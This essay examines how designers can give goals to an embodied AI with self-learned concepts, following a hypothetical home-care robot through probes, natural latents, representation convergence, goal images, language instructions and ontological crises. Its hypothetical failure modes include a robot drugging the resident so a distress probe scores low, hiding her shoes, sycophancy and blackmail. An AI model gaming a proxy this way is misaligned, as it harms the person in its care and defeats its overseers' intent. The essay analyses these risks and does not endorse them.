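The second probe correctly classifies every situation the makers thought of, but it gives an unconscious woman the best score in the table. No choice of weights and threshold would classify all five situations correctly, because the code for stretching lies on the straight line between the codes for the two emergencies on the floor. The robot needs another number, such as one that records whether she answers when it speaks to her.

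More examples will help only if the model already has a single state that covers distress in all its forms. The examples then only have to distinguish that state from the other candidates, not trace the boundary of the concept, so a handful of varied ones may be enough. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make the same observation about babies, who learn a new word from a few examples and so must have mostly worked out the possible meanings before they hear it.

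Before choosing their examples, the makers can also check what categories the model has. *Asking without Telling* (2020) describes a method for language models that trains a classifier on a yes-or-no task but makes it first sort each input into one of several subclasses, without specifying what those subclasses should be. In the language models BERT and ELMo, some of the resulting subclasses matched human categories, such as whether a name belongs to a person. Others drew distinctions that the standard labels don't, such as between large and small numbers. A similar method might show that the robot's model groups fainting with napping, which the makers would want to know before trusting any probe.

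### Natural latents

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so that very different learners will arrive at them. This gives a reason to expect the agent's model to contain the concept. Wentworth and Lorell work out conditions under which one learner can rely on another having the same concept.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. Each hidden variable has to account for everything that connects the two observations, a condition called mediation:

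$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

Alice's variable is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that either observation alone is enough to work it out:

$$H(\Lambda^A \mid X_1) \le \varepsilon, \qquad H(\Lambda^A \mid X_2) \le \varepsilon.$$

$H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits, and $\varepsilon$ is zero in the exact case. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent of Alice's is a function of $\Lambda^B$, whichever hidden variable Bob uses. Both observations carry the full information about $\Lambda^A$, and $\Lambda^B$ must contain all the information they share. Only natural latents have this guarantee, because Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his hidden variable, and Alice's concept would then have to be recoverable from $X_1$ alone.

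Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas yields the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, examining one chunk gives almost no further information about another. The result also holds when its conditions are only approximately met. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes the median of each. The second batch leaves on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, and the theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines that median to within about 0.12 bits.

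A broken hip is a little like temperature in that it affects many observations, including how the resident crosses the bedroom in the morning and the kitchen at night. A robot that predicts both well probably has to represent the injury somewhere. It is less likely to represent a moment of fright that shows once in her voice, because nothing else it observes has to depend on that moment. Harm is an even worse candidate, because whether keeping her off her stepladder harms her depends partly on what she wants from her life. The theory therefore offers the most support for lasting physical conditions and the least for the judgements that the makers care about.

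Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist, and that the guarantee requires the two agents to agree in their predictions about the same observations. The guarantee also doesn't help locate the concept, which was the makers' difficulty with agents A, B and C.

### How far trained networks agree

Wentworth and Lorell think convergence is largely the default in practice. As part of the evidence, they cite the platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis holds that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when the networks learn from different kinds of data, such as text and images.

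Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, describe the original test and repeat it under harder conditions. The test uses 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image $i$, a vision model picks the $k = 10$ most similar images, $N_k^{a}(i)$, and a language model picks the ten captions most similar to the caption of $i$, $N_k^{b}(i)$. The score is the average overlap between the two lists:

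$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^{a}(i) \cap N_k^{b}(i)|}{k}.$$

The score for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama is 0.135, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues had found that stronger language models scored higher.

With so few images, though, two models may agree only because the pool contains no closer match. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the pool to 15 million, the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger pools, so a flaw in the measure alone doesn't explain the fall. For example, given a picture of a car and enough alternatives, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Agreement stays steady if the lists of closest matches grow with the pool, to one per cent of its size,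 which indicates that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models have overlapping *Umwelten*, to use Uexküll's word.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different fault. Some similarity measures give higher scores to wider networks even when the networks have nothing in common, and taking the best match over many layers raises the scores of deeper ones. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times to estimate the score expected by chance, and counted only the excess. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between score and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the whole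 pattern of similarities, but left it near 0.85 for one based on the overlap of nearest neighbours. They infer that networks converge on which things are close to which, but not on the overall geometry.

Later work has reopened part of this. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the global trend, so global convergence remains undecided. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the global and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but grants that nobody agrees on what the networks are converging to.

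The level of detail matters more to the robot's makers than the choice of measure. Both camps can accept that networks tend to separate people from furniture. But the robot must also tell a woman in pain from the same woman dozing in the same chair, and Koepke and colleagues found images and text least alike on such distinctions within a category. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that without some criterion for what a representation is about, people applying the hypothesis may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation. For example, two robots' representations could match perfectly when both are tracking the floor instead of the woman.

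### Convergence and a different body

Photographers choose what to photograph, and writers describe what people notice. Koepke and colleagues say that one would expect overlapping internet data to produce broad agreement between models. Convergence among models trained on text and photographs could therefore reflect a shared human source as much as the structure of the world, and these experiments can't separate the two.

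In the closest test to the robot's case, *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained world models to predict the results of actions in five simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze and pushing an object. The models differed in the ready-made vision network that supplied their input. As the models learned to predict, those whose vision network was a transformer, the design behind most current language models, tended to develop more similar internal states. The internal states of models that used ResNet, an older type of vision network, remained different from the rest.

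Li and colleagues also tested whether one model could use another's states. They joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, trained only a small adapter between them, and used the hybrid to plan. The hybrids succeeded in 72 to 90 per cent of runs in one maze task, PointMaze, and in 0 to 64 per cent in another, Wall. The two worst hybrids on Wall both took their first layers from the same model, which was already a weaker planner on that task.

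This is better evidence for the makers than comparisons of captions and pictures, because the models predict consequences and a planner has to use the result. But the models in each comparison had the same actions and the same simulated world. Changing just the vision network prevented convergence in one case, and changing the body would also alter what the agent can do and feel.

None of this shows that a different body leads to alien concepts. The natural latent argument does not depend on human data, and it applies wherever the robot and its makers observe the same things. Both can observe where the walls are and whether the resident is in the room, so their concepts of these should agree. But people know pain partly by feeling it, which the robot does not, though it might learn the concept from human text.

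### Finding the concept

If the robot's model contains the concept, a probe with enough well-chosen labels can often find it. Concepts that people struggle to label are harder to find. One idea is to start with a model in which the makers have already located a concept such as "distress", then translate that concept into the robot's internal representation.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did something like this for text. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a passage. Their method, vec2vec, translates one model's embeddings into another's without training on any passage embedded by both. It uses two separate sets of a million passages, and is trained so that its output is indistinguishable from the target model's real embeddings, translating there and back returns the original, and similar passages remain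 similar. Among 8,192 candidates, the translated embedding was closest to the right one in 82 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of models.

This is compatible with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues that observations alone cannot fix the form of learned concepts, because vec2vec has a built-in bias about what a good translation looks like. When Jha and colleagues removed the requirement to preserve similarities, accuracy for one pair of models dropped from 91 per cent to zero. For text models, a designer who picks the right bias can evidently do without labels.

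The method is much less reliable when the data or models differ more. On medical records, which are unlike the Wikipedia-based text it trained on, accuracy for some pairs of models fell to 1 per cent. Accuracy in translating to and from CLIP, a model of both images and text, ranged from zero to 72 per cent. Training is also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. Their conjecture covers only models with the same objective and the same kind of data. It does not cover a robot with pressure sensors in its gripper, which differs from a text model in both respects.

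*Finding Goals in the World Model* proposes looking for the operator in the robot's world model and inferring her utility function, favouring simple functions that her behaviour serves better than random behaviour would. If she reaches for the phone whenever her chest hurts, the robot can learn that she wants help without anyone labelling the pain. But the proposal lists serious gaps. It is unclear even in principle how to identify the separate computations inside a neural network, and the search may prefer "agents" that are simpler and more effective than a human, such as a thermometer or a chess program. In the flat, it could well pick the hallway thermostat instead of the operator. The inferred utility function could also be strange if the model's concepts differ greatly from human ones. The proposal is a research plan with one toy implementation, and it avoids the need for labels by relying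 on a way to identify the operator in the model, which is still an unsolved problem.

### Optimising for a learned concept

If the makers do find a state that tracks distress, attaching the goal to that state is better than attaching it to the wristband. A robot that plans by its own estimate of the resident's condition gains nothing from hiding the wristband, because its model predicts that she would be just as badly hurt.

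The robot now searches for plans with low distress scores, and this search can pick out the probe's errors as readily as good plans. Suppose it compares 10,000 plans. A hundred of them would leave the resident comfortable, and the probe scores these at 0.1. The rest would leave her in distress, and the probe scores them at 0.6, except for ten that it misjudges and scores at 0. The probe is right about 99.9 per cent of the plans, but the robot always picks one of those ten because it chooses the lowest score. With the second probe in the table, such a plan might be to put sleeping tablets in her tea. That would move her to about $(0.1, 0.0)$, where her score would be as low as the unconscious woman's.

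*Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*, a forum post, points out that if a designer defines "human" by a neural network that recognises people in images, an AI could satisfy the definition while changing the person in ways that images don't show, for example by drugging or even replacing her. The evidence on convergence does not remove this worry. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that two representations can have the same structure on one set of inputs and differ on others, so any claim that they agree holds only for the inputs tested. A planner that searches hard will reach states unlike any its designers tested, and the representations may differ there.

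A more hopeful commenter on the forum post argued that learning systems will acquire common sense because it helps them predict, and that common sense already deals with most such cases. Another participant replied with the example of an AI whose objective refers to whatever someone types on a keyboard. If a cat walks across the keys, the AI may understand that no human typed the result and still have no reason to ignore it. This reply is right about a goal attached at a fixed point. The robot's model may represent the tablets, and even the fact that nobody asked her, but the probe reads only the two numbers that the makers connected to the goal. The makers could try to point the goal at "what we meant" instead, but that is also a learned concept, and the search can exploit it too.

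The makers can collect the plans that the robot ranks highest, judge them, and fit the probe again. Each round removes errors that they can recognise, but they won't catch the plan that uses the tablets if a drugged woman and a sleeping one look the same on the recordings. They can also restrict the robot to plans that resemble their examples, so that the probe is used only on plans like those it was fitted to, at least until further learning changes the model. But then the robot can't help in ways the makers never thought of, which was the reason for letting it learn.

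## Giving goals through language, demonstration and the senses

Engineers already give robots goals by showing a robot arm a photograph of the finished job, typing an instruction, or steering the arm through the task for it to copy. Fairly often, the arm then does what they meant. Anyone who claims that nobody can give an agent a goal from outside has to explain these cases, particularly since some of the robots use concepts that no designer defined.

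### A photograph as the goal

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) describe a robot arm that takes its goal from an image. They first trained an encoder, a network that turns video into lists of numbers, on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained the network to predict the numbers for those parts, without any object labels. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network on under 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to predict how the encoder's numbers would change when the arm moved. They gave it no information about what task the arm was doing or whether it succeeded.

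To set a goal, an operator supplies a picture of the desired result. The encoder turns the picture into a code $z_g$, and the planner searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest score

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(\hat a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1.$$

Here $s_k$ is the current position of the arm's gripper, $z_k$ is the code for the current camera image, and $P$ is the code the model predicts for the image after $T$ actions. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted code and the goal code. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again.

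The encoder translates the goal into the numbers the robot uses to represent the world, so the operator doesn't need to know which of them stand for the cup. Agents A, B and C did this translation themselves when they fitted the makers' ratings.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. It always moved the gripper to the right place. It grasped a cup in 65 per cent of trials and a box in 25 per cent, and it moved the cup to a new position in 80 per cent and the box in 65 per cent. Octo, an imitation-learning model that also received goal images, moved the cup in 15 per cent of trials and the box in 10 per cent. But the operators did part of the planning for the tasks that involved moving an object. They supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one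 of it near its destination, and the planner switched between the pictures on a fixed schedule. The operators also tried camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) did not use the intermediate pictures. It used a newer version of the same encoder and trained much larger predictors, with up to 8 billion parameters, on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Given one picture of the final state, the largest model grasped an object in 67 per cent of runs, lifted one in 50 per cent, and picked one up and placed it elsewhere in 27 per cent.

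One of their simulated tasks shows what a robot must learn before it can use a picture as its goal. The arm had to push an object towards a target and return to its starting position, so the starting and goal images differed only in the object's position. Any movement of the object towards the target counted as success. Only models trained with at least about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations succeeded, although models trained with a hundredth of that could steer the gripper to a chosen position. All the models had the same encoder, so they received the same code for the goal. The less trained ones evidently failed because they could not predict well enough how pushing would move the object.

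A picture also doesn't specify which of its features matter. Suppose the home robot's makers give it a goal photograph of the resident's armchair, taken on a bright afternoon with a cup of tea beside it. One dim evening, the robot has time either to bring tea or to switch on the lamps. A robot that codes the scene with one number for the cup and one for the light has the goal $(1, 1)$. Bringing tea leads to $(1, 0.5)$, at a distance of 0.5, and switching on the lamps leads to $(0, 1)$, at a distance of 1, so it brings the tea. Another robot uses one number for the cup and three for the light in different parts of the room. Bringing tea now leaves a distance of 1.5, 0.5 for each light number, while switching on the lamps still leaves a distance of 1, so this robot switches on the lamps. Both robots have the same photograph and would count the same scene as a perfect match, but they rank the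 imperfect results differently.

V-JEPA 2 divides each image into 256 patches, represents each patch with 1,408 numbers, and computes its score by adding up the differences over all of them. A cup may cover one or two patches, while a change in the light can affect the whole picture. The encoder's training encourages it to ignore some details because they are unpredictable, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, but the score doesn't depend on which details the operator cares about.

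The score also depends only on the predicted final state. If the picture shows the resident in her armchair, dragging her there scores as well as helping her there. Somebody also has to stage the picture, which Zholus and colleagues did by running the arm through a set motion and placing the object in its grip by hand. That is easy with a cup, but nobody can photograph in advance how the flat should look after every possible accident.

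### An instruction in words

Giving the goal in words avoids the staging problem. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Pezzulo and colleagues point out that several such models start from a language model already trained on text, because text is much more plentiful than recordings of robots. The robot's designers then train the model on recordings of robots at work to teach it which movements go with which instructions.

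Zholus and colleagues tested two of these models, $\pi_{0.5}$ and $\pi_0$-FAST, on the same tasks as their own model. The table gives success rates on a real robot arm.

| Model | Form of the goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | One image | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | One image | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
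| $\pi_0$-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |

Zholus and colleagues warn against comparing the models directly, because they differ in training as well as in the form of the goal. The most informative results are from $\pi_{0.5}$, which failed every time it was told to lift an object, yet completed more than half of the pick-and-place runs, which also require lifting. Zholus and colleagues suspect that verbs such as "lift" were rare in the recordings used to adapt the model to this kind of arm. If they are right, the arm could make the movement, and the underlying language model could presumably use "lift" correctly in a sentence, but training had not connected the two. That would be an instance of the symbol grounding problem in a working robot, and more recordings with "lift" in the instruction might fix this gap.

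*JEPA Dots* (2026) keeps the two kinds of learning further apart. One part of the model learns to predict the results of actions regardless of the instruction, and another learns to represent the task from a sentence encoded by a separate, frozen text model. The system succeeded in 84.9 per cent of runs overall, against about 70 per cent for systems that used ready-made V-JEPA features. On LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks in simulation, it succeeded in 64.8 per cent. This is encouraging for the home robot's makers, because it suggests that a model of how things move can take instructions in language without being built out of language. But the two parts learned together, from data in which people had already matched sentences to tasks.

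The instruction "Put the cup on the table" works because the recordings contain many cups and tables. "Keep the resident from harm" is harder because it has no typical movement, and the right action is sometimes to do nothing. A robot trained on text will have processed the word "harm" very often, which gives it far more information than the makers' line of code would. But it may not connect the word to what its cameras show.

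### Safety rules

Several groups have tried to supply that connection with written rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduces ASIMOV, a large benchmark of text and images. It tests general-purpose AI models on semantic safety, which depends on what a situation means and not just on avoiding collisions. The paper also proposes "constitutions", lists of rules in ordinary language for a robot to follow. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots had a few abstract laws, but here generative models draft rules against particular undesirable situations and then summarise them. Automatically amending the rules can raise a model's rate of agreement with the benchmark, whether a person or a model wrote the original rules.

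*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) argues for generating rules from data on the grounds that a hand-written constitution copes badly with the many unsafe situations that are individually rare. Its rules and test cases both come from science fiction, where writers have already imagined many ways for a robot to go wrong. This is a sensible way to find unusual cases, but most accidents in an elderly woman's flat are too ordinary for novelists to write about.

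These benchmarks measure whether a model judges a described or pictured situation correctly, which is necessary for safe behaviour but doesn't ensure it. *VLA-JEPA* (2026), which tests several models on a real arm, mentions that the arm frequently crossed its predefined safety boundaries when picking up peaches, because of their irregular shape. This was a side observation in an experiment with ten trials per task, which didn't test whether the arm would obey a written rule. Still, it shows how a robot could break a rule it had judged correctly, for example by answering every question about frail skin correctly and then gripping the resident's arm too hard.

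### Demonstration and correction

A teacher can also steer the robot through a task while it records its camera images and movements. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, the robot learns to take the action the teacher took in a similar situation. It must already be able to tell which situations are similar, but it doesn't need to know what the teacher was trying to achieve.

*VLA-JEPA* reports that when $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ missed an object, they did not open the gripper and try again, because their training data contained no second attempts. The robots had learned the movements of a successful grasp and carried on as though the grasp had worked. If they had instead learned from the demonstrations that the goal was to hold the object, they would have had a reason to retry.

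The model that *VLA-JEPA* proposes did open its gripper and try again. Its designers had first trained it on videos of people, who often need more than one attempt. Retrying is useful, but it isn't evidence that the model had the goal either, since the model may have copied retrying as well. Retrying also gave it no obvious advantage on bananas, where it and $\pi_{0.5}$ both succeeded in about half of their trials.

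A robot can learn from recordings of a teacher without learning what the teacher was trying to do. To prepare Octo for their comparison, Assran and colleagues used hindsight relabelling, which takes a random stretch of a recording and treats a frame from up to 20 steps later as the goal of the arm's movements. If the teacher accidentally spills tea on the carpet, the robot is trained to reach that state as if it were the goal. This training makes the robot better at reaching states, but somebody still has to tell it which ones to reach.

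Correction supplies some of what a demonstration leaves out. A teacher who says "no" when the robot reaches for the stepladder tells it something about the outcomes she wants, as the makers' ratings did. Language models receive a great deal of such correction through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its training. Heylighen (2026) warns in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, a paper on whether AI systems have goals and feelings, that the pressure to satisfy users makes these models sycophantic. The home robot would face the same pressure, and if the resident scolds it whenever it mentions her medication, it may learn to stop doing so.

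Paolo and colleagues argue that aligning an embodied agent with human values would be more natural than aligning a language model, because adjusting a goal is easier than editing a huge collection of text, and because people already know how to raise children and train pets. They accept that such agents would still need oversight. The first reason assumes, contrary to the argument about reference, that designers can define the goal. The second reason is better, but a trainer relies on a puppy's innate hunger and interest in company. A robot would also need some existing motivation for the teacher's approval to act on.

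Pezzulo and colleagues propose a more ambitious approach than correction, in which an embodied agent that grew up in continuous contact with people might build its world model jointly with them, including their norms and values. Children learn partly this way. If this worked for robots, their makers would have less need to translate goals into concepts unfamiliar to them, because the robot would have formed its concepts alongside people. Pezzulo and colleagues present this as a direction for research and say it would need considerable advances in how machines learn from interaction.

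### Costs wired in by the designer

The V-JEPA models descend from a proposal that Yann LeCun, one of the developers of V-JEPA 2, made in 2022 for an autonomous intelligent machine. His proposal includes a more permanent way to give an agent goals. The designer wires in an intrinsic cost, which learning cannot change, and the agent trains a critic that estimates how much of this cost lies ahead. The agent then chooses actions that lead to states $s$ with a low total

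$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s),$$

where the $IC_i$ are the intrinsic terms, the $TC_j$ are the critic's terms, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ are weights.

Terms for a low battery or an overloaded joint are easy to write because a sensor measures the quantity directly. LeCun also suggested a term that would reward an agent for perceiving joy in the people around it. No sensor measures joy, so the designer would have to know which part of the state $s$ varies with it. Since $s$ comes from the agent's own perception and world model, this is again the problem of agents A, B and C. The designer could instead train a detector of happy faces beforehand and freeze it, but the cost would then depend on a proxy. Heylighen recalls Yudkowsky's old example of what could go wrong, in which a superintelligent machine measures happiness by smiles and fills the universe with tiny smiling faces.

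Heylighen also objects to the weights. People choose by many criteria at once, most of which they couldn't list, and even with a list they couldn't say whether one criterion matters three times as much as another or only one and a half times. The home robot's designer would have to decide in advance how many minutes of the resident's annoyance are worth a small reduction in her risk of falling. He argues that organisms never add everything up into one number, and that evolution has instead given them many partly independent mechanisms. His objection suggests that wired-in costs suit a few physical limits, such as a maximum gripping force, better than a full account of what is good for someone.

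Wired-in objectives do work when what they refer to can be measured. Paolo and colleagues point to the systems that choose what people see on social media. They consider these systems closer to embodiment than language models, because the systems learn almost entirely from interacting with their users. The designers set attention as the objective, and the systems build their own model of each user as they pursue it. The objective refers to exactly what the designers meant, but Paolo and colleagues note that such systems can still encourage addictive behaviour.

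### Values learned from human text

A robot built on a language model might not need anyone to define harm for it, because the model was trained on what people say about harm. Heylighen gives the fullest argument for this. A language model learns to continue human texts, and the people who write them mostly approve of decent behaviour and condemn crimes, so a continuation that most people would find acceptable is more probable than one they would find monstrous. He says that a model asked for a design that maximises paperclip production will not propose using human bodies as raw material, since nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

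Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis, which says that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, does not apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. He also holds that they have no goals of their own. An organism has to keep itself alive, and evolution has given it drives for doing so. A language model has nothing to maintain, so it has "acquired preferences" and works towards goals that its users supply. Heylighen thinks a robot body could in principle connect the model's words to the world, but would not give the model a drive.

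Heylighen's claim about absorbed values is too strong. Human writing includes plenty of crime fiction and court reports, which a model that predicts text well must also be able to continue. He worries that a model might help a user avoid dismissal by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss, and he relies on extra training to prevent this. He shows only that such a model has a detailed representation of human values and some tendency to follow them. Having no drive of its own wouldn't make a robot safe, either. If the resident's daughter asked it to prevent falls, it could hide the resident's shoes.

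Pezzulo and colleagues agree that current systems largely lack goals, but disagree about what text can supply. They argue that people learn to act before they learn to talk, so the word "fragile" is tied from the start to the experience of handling things that break. Caring about others, in their view, likewise depends on bodily systems for feeling and attachment. They ask whether a designer can add such capacities to a finished model or has to build them in from the beginning. They offer no experiment that decides this and acknowledge that nobody yet knows which features of living things are essential and which are accidents of evolution.

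The two papers agree more than they seem to, because Heylighen claims only that language models imitate human value judgements well for situations *described in text*. The home robot has camera images, and it must turn them into a description before it can apply the values found in text. If the resident is unconscious in her armchair and the robot describes her as "elderly woman resting", it will let her rest even if its values are excellent. Pezzulo and colleagues give good reasons to expect mistakes at this step, but not to think they are unavoidable.

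There is some evidence that words can acquire a connection to a world after the language model is complete. The Transmitter's *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* describes a project by Robert Yang's company Altera, which placed 1,000 agents in the computer game Minecraft. Each agent combined a language model with separate modules for memory and for selecting actions. According to the essay, a language model by itself has only a "world-of-words model", but when one of these agents asks another for a pickaxe, both know what the word refers to in the game. That is fair within the game, but Minecraft's programmers had already decided what a pickaxe is and given it a name. Objects in the flat don't come with names, so the robot has to work out for itself which of them a word applies to.

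### Whether these systems refute the argument

V-JEPA 2 refutes the bold claim that nobody can give a goal to an agent with a self-organised world model. Its encoder formed its own features, and an operator who understands none of them can still set a goal through the robot's own camera after the encoder has finished learning. The narrower argument about reference always allowed goals set this way, since it covers only goals that somebody writes down in advance. The self-organisation was only partial, because people chose the videos and steered the arm in the recordings.

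Robots trained to follow written instructions fall mostly outside the narrower argument, which was about agents that form their concepts for themselves. Designers make sure that these robots learn their concepts from human language and from recordings that people have matched to it. They can therefore write "put the cup on the table" before training begins and be fairly confident that the finished robot will respond correctly. The third step of the argument, that designers cannot predict the form of the agent's concepts, is still true of the numbers inside the network, but designers don't need to predict those numbers if they can count on the network to respond to the words. Many of the robots that engineers are now building learn in this way, which limits the argument's practical importance.

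Of the four routes, goal images and teaching convey a goal through the agent's own experience. They would work even for a robot that had learned everything by acting in the flat and had never encountered language, provided it could recognise what the picture or the teacher was showing. An instruction in words relies on other people's experience, which the robot has learned about from their writing. A wired-in cost that depends only on a sensor reading requires no experience, but one that depends on a learned state needs one of the other routes to establish what that state means.

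This is a problem for the home robot's makers, whose original goal concerned harm. The routes that suit a robot with its own concepts work best for states that a camera can record or movements that a teacher can perform, and harm is neither. Teachers can correct the robot when it misjudges harm, but only in cases that arise and that they recognise. Language is the only route that conveys a ready-made concept of harm, but it also depends most on the robot having taken its concepts from people.

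## What happens to a goal when the world model changes

Suppose the makers have found the right state in the robot's model and attached the goal to it. As the robot keeps learning, each update adjusts the network that turns its camera images into the internal state $z$, but the goal vector $w$ stays fixed. Nothing in the training keeps $z$ matched to $w$, because many different codes predict equally well, as with agents A, B and C.

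For example, suppose further training rotates Agent A's code by one degree a night while its goal vector stays at $(1, 0)$. After $n$ nights, a situation first coded as $(z_1, z_2)$ gets the score $z_1 \cos n^\circ + z_2 \sin n^\circ$.

| Night | Score for armchair | Score for stove | Where the robot goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Armchair |
| 30 | 0.83 | 0.57 | Armchair |
| 45 | 0.71 | 0.71 | Either |
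| 60 | 0.54 | 0.79 | Stove |

For six weeks the makers would see the robot go where they wanted. Its predictions would be as good on night 60 as on the first night, so testing them would not reveal the problem. Real training would not turn the code so evenly, but nothing in it keeps the code fixed.

In this example the robot's concepts stay the same and only the numbers for them change. An ontological shift changes the basic concepts of a world model, so a goal stated in the old concepts may no longer have a clear meaning. Demski and Garrabrant call this problem an ontological crisis. The robot might begin with a single state for "resident lying still" and, after a winter of experience, have one state for "asleep" and another for "unconscious". A goal that refers to "lying still" then needs a value for each new state.

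### Carrying a utility function into a new model

One method for doing this comes from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He assumes that the old and new models each have a finite number of hidden states, and that the programmer has defined a utility function $U_0$ on the old ones. The method looks for a map $\phi$ that takes each new state $s'$ to a probability distribution over old states $s$. The new utility is then the average

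$$U_1(s') = \sum_{s} \phi(s \mid s')\, U_0(s).$$

To find $\phi$, de Blanc pairs it with a second map, $\psi$, from old states to new ones, and asks that each model be able to stand in for the other. Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ be the two models' transition matrices for action $x$, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ the matrices that give the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Then for every action

$$\psi\, T_0^x\, \phi \approx T_1^x, \qquad A_0\, \phi \approx A_1,$$

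and the same should hold in the other direction. In words, translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating back should give nearly the new model's prediction. A search program adjusts both maps to make the mismatch as small as it can.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and treated the new middle cell as about half the old second cell and half the old third. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and the other cells got 0, as desired. If the old utilities had risen along the corridor as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the middle cell would have received about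 1/2.

The method does worse when one old state splits into two. Suppose the makers rated ten recordings of the resident lying still. In nine she was asleep, which they rated 1, and in one she was unconscious, which they rated 0, so "lying still" got the average, 0.9. Once the robot can tell the two apart, each new state corresponds entirely to "lying still", so the formula gives both of them 0.9 instead of 1 for sleep and 0 for unconsciousness. The robot can now detect that she is unconscious, but it values that state as highly as sleep.

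For most splits, copying is right. If the robot learns to tell whether she is lying on her left side or her right, both states should keep 0.9. But the old utility function cannot show which kind of split has occurred. At most it fixes the weighted average,

$$0.9\, u_{\text{asleep}} + 0.1\, u_{\text{unconscious}} = 0.9,$$

which is true if the values are 1 and 0, and equally true if both are 0.9. De Blanc's map depends only on what the two models predict, and how much unconsciousness matters is not a prediction.

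De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also suggests that programmers could describe a family of possible models and translate the utility function into each one before switching the agent on. To do that, they would need to know roughly which concepts the agent might form, and the makers of a self-organised agent don't know this.

### Goals that turn out to be undefined

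When a state splits, each new state is easy to trace back to the old one. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014) describes a case where the new model contains nothing that the goal refers to. Programmers tell an AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark thinks a goal such as making human life meaningful could also turn out to refer to nothing.

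De Blanc's method would still assign utilities here, since $\phi$ maps each new state to a mixture of old ones. But if the old model predicted the same sensor readings whether or not a soul was saved, many maps would fit equally well and give different utilities. The AI would keep pursuing the utilities given by whichever map the search happened to find.

The concept of harm is unlikely to disappear when the robot's world model changes, because any accurate model of the flat would include an injury such as a broken hip. The vaguer parts of the makers' goal are more likely to become ambiguous. A robot told to respect what the resident really wants might learn that her stated wishes, her habits and what she approves of afterwards are three different things, and its goal could then refer to any of them.

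Tegmark concludes that only goals expressed in physical quantities, such as arrangements of particles, are guaranteed to stay well defined, and that nobody knows of one that is also desirable. But even a goal that looks purely physical may not stay well defined. De Blanc's opening example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects in its model, so it has to reinterpret its goal.

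Tegmark also argues that an AI that comes to understand itself may subvert its goal, as people subvert their genes' "goal" of reproduction by using contraceptives. This comparison supports him less than it seems to because, as he says himself, people feel loyal to their emotional preferences and not to the genetic goal behind them. Someone who uses contraception therefore keeps her own goals, which never included the genetic one. The example shows that a process can shape an agent without giving it the goal the process favours, but it does not show an agent giving up a goal because it has understood that goal.

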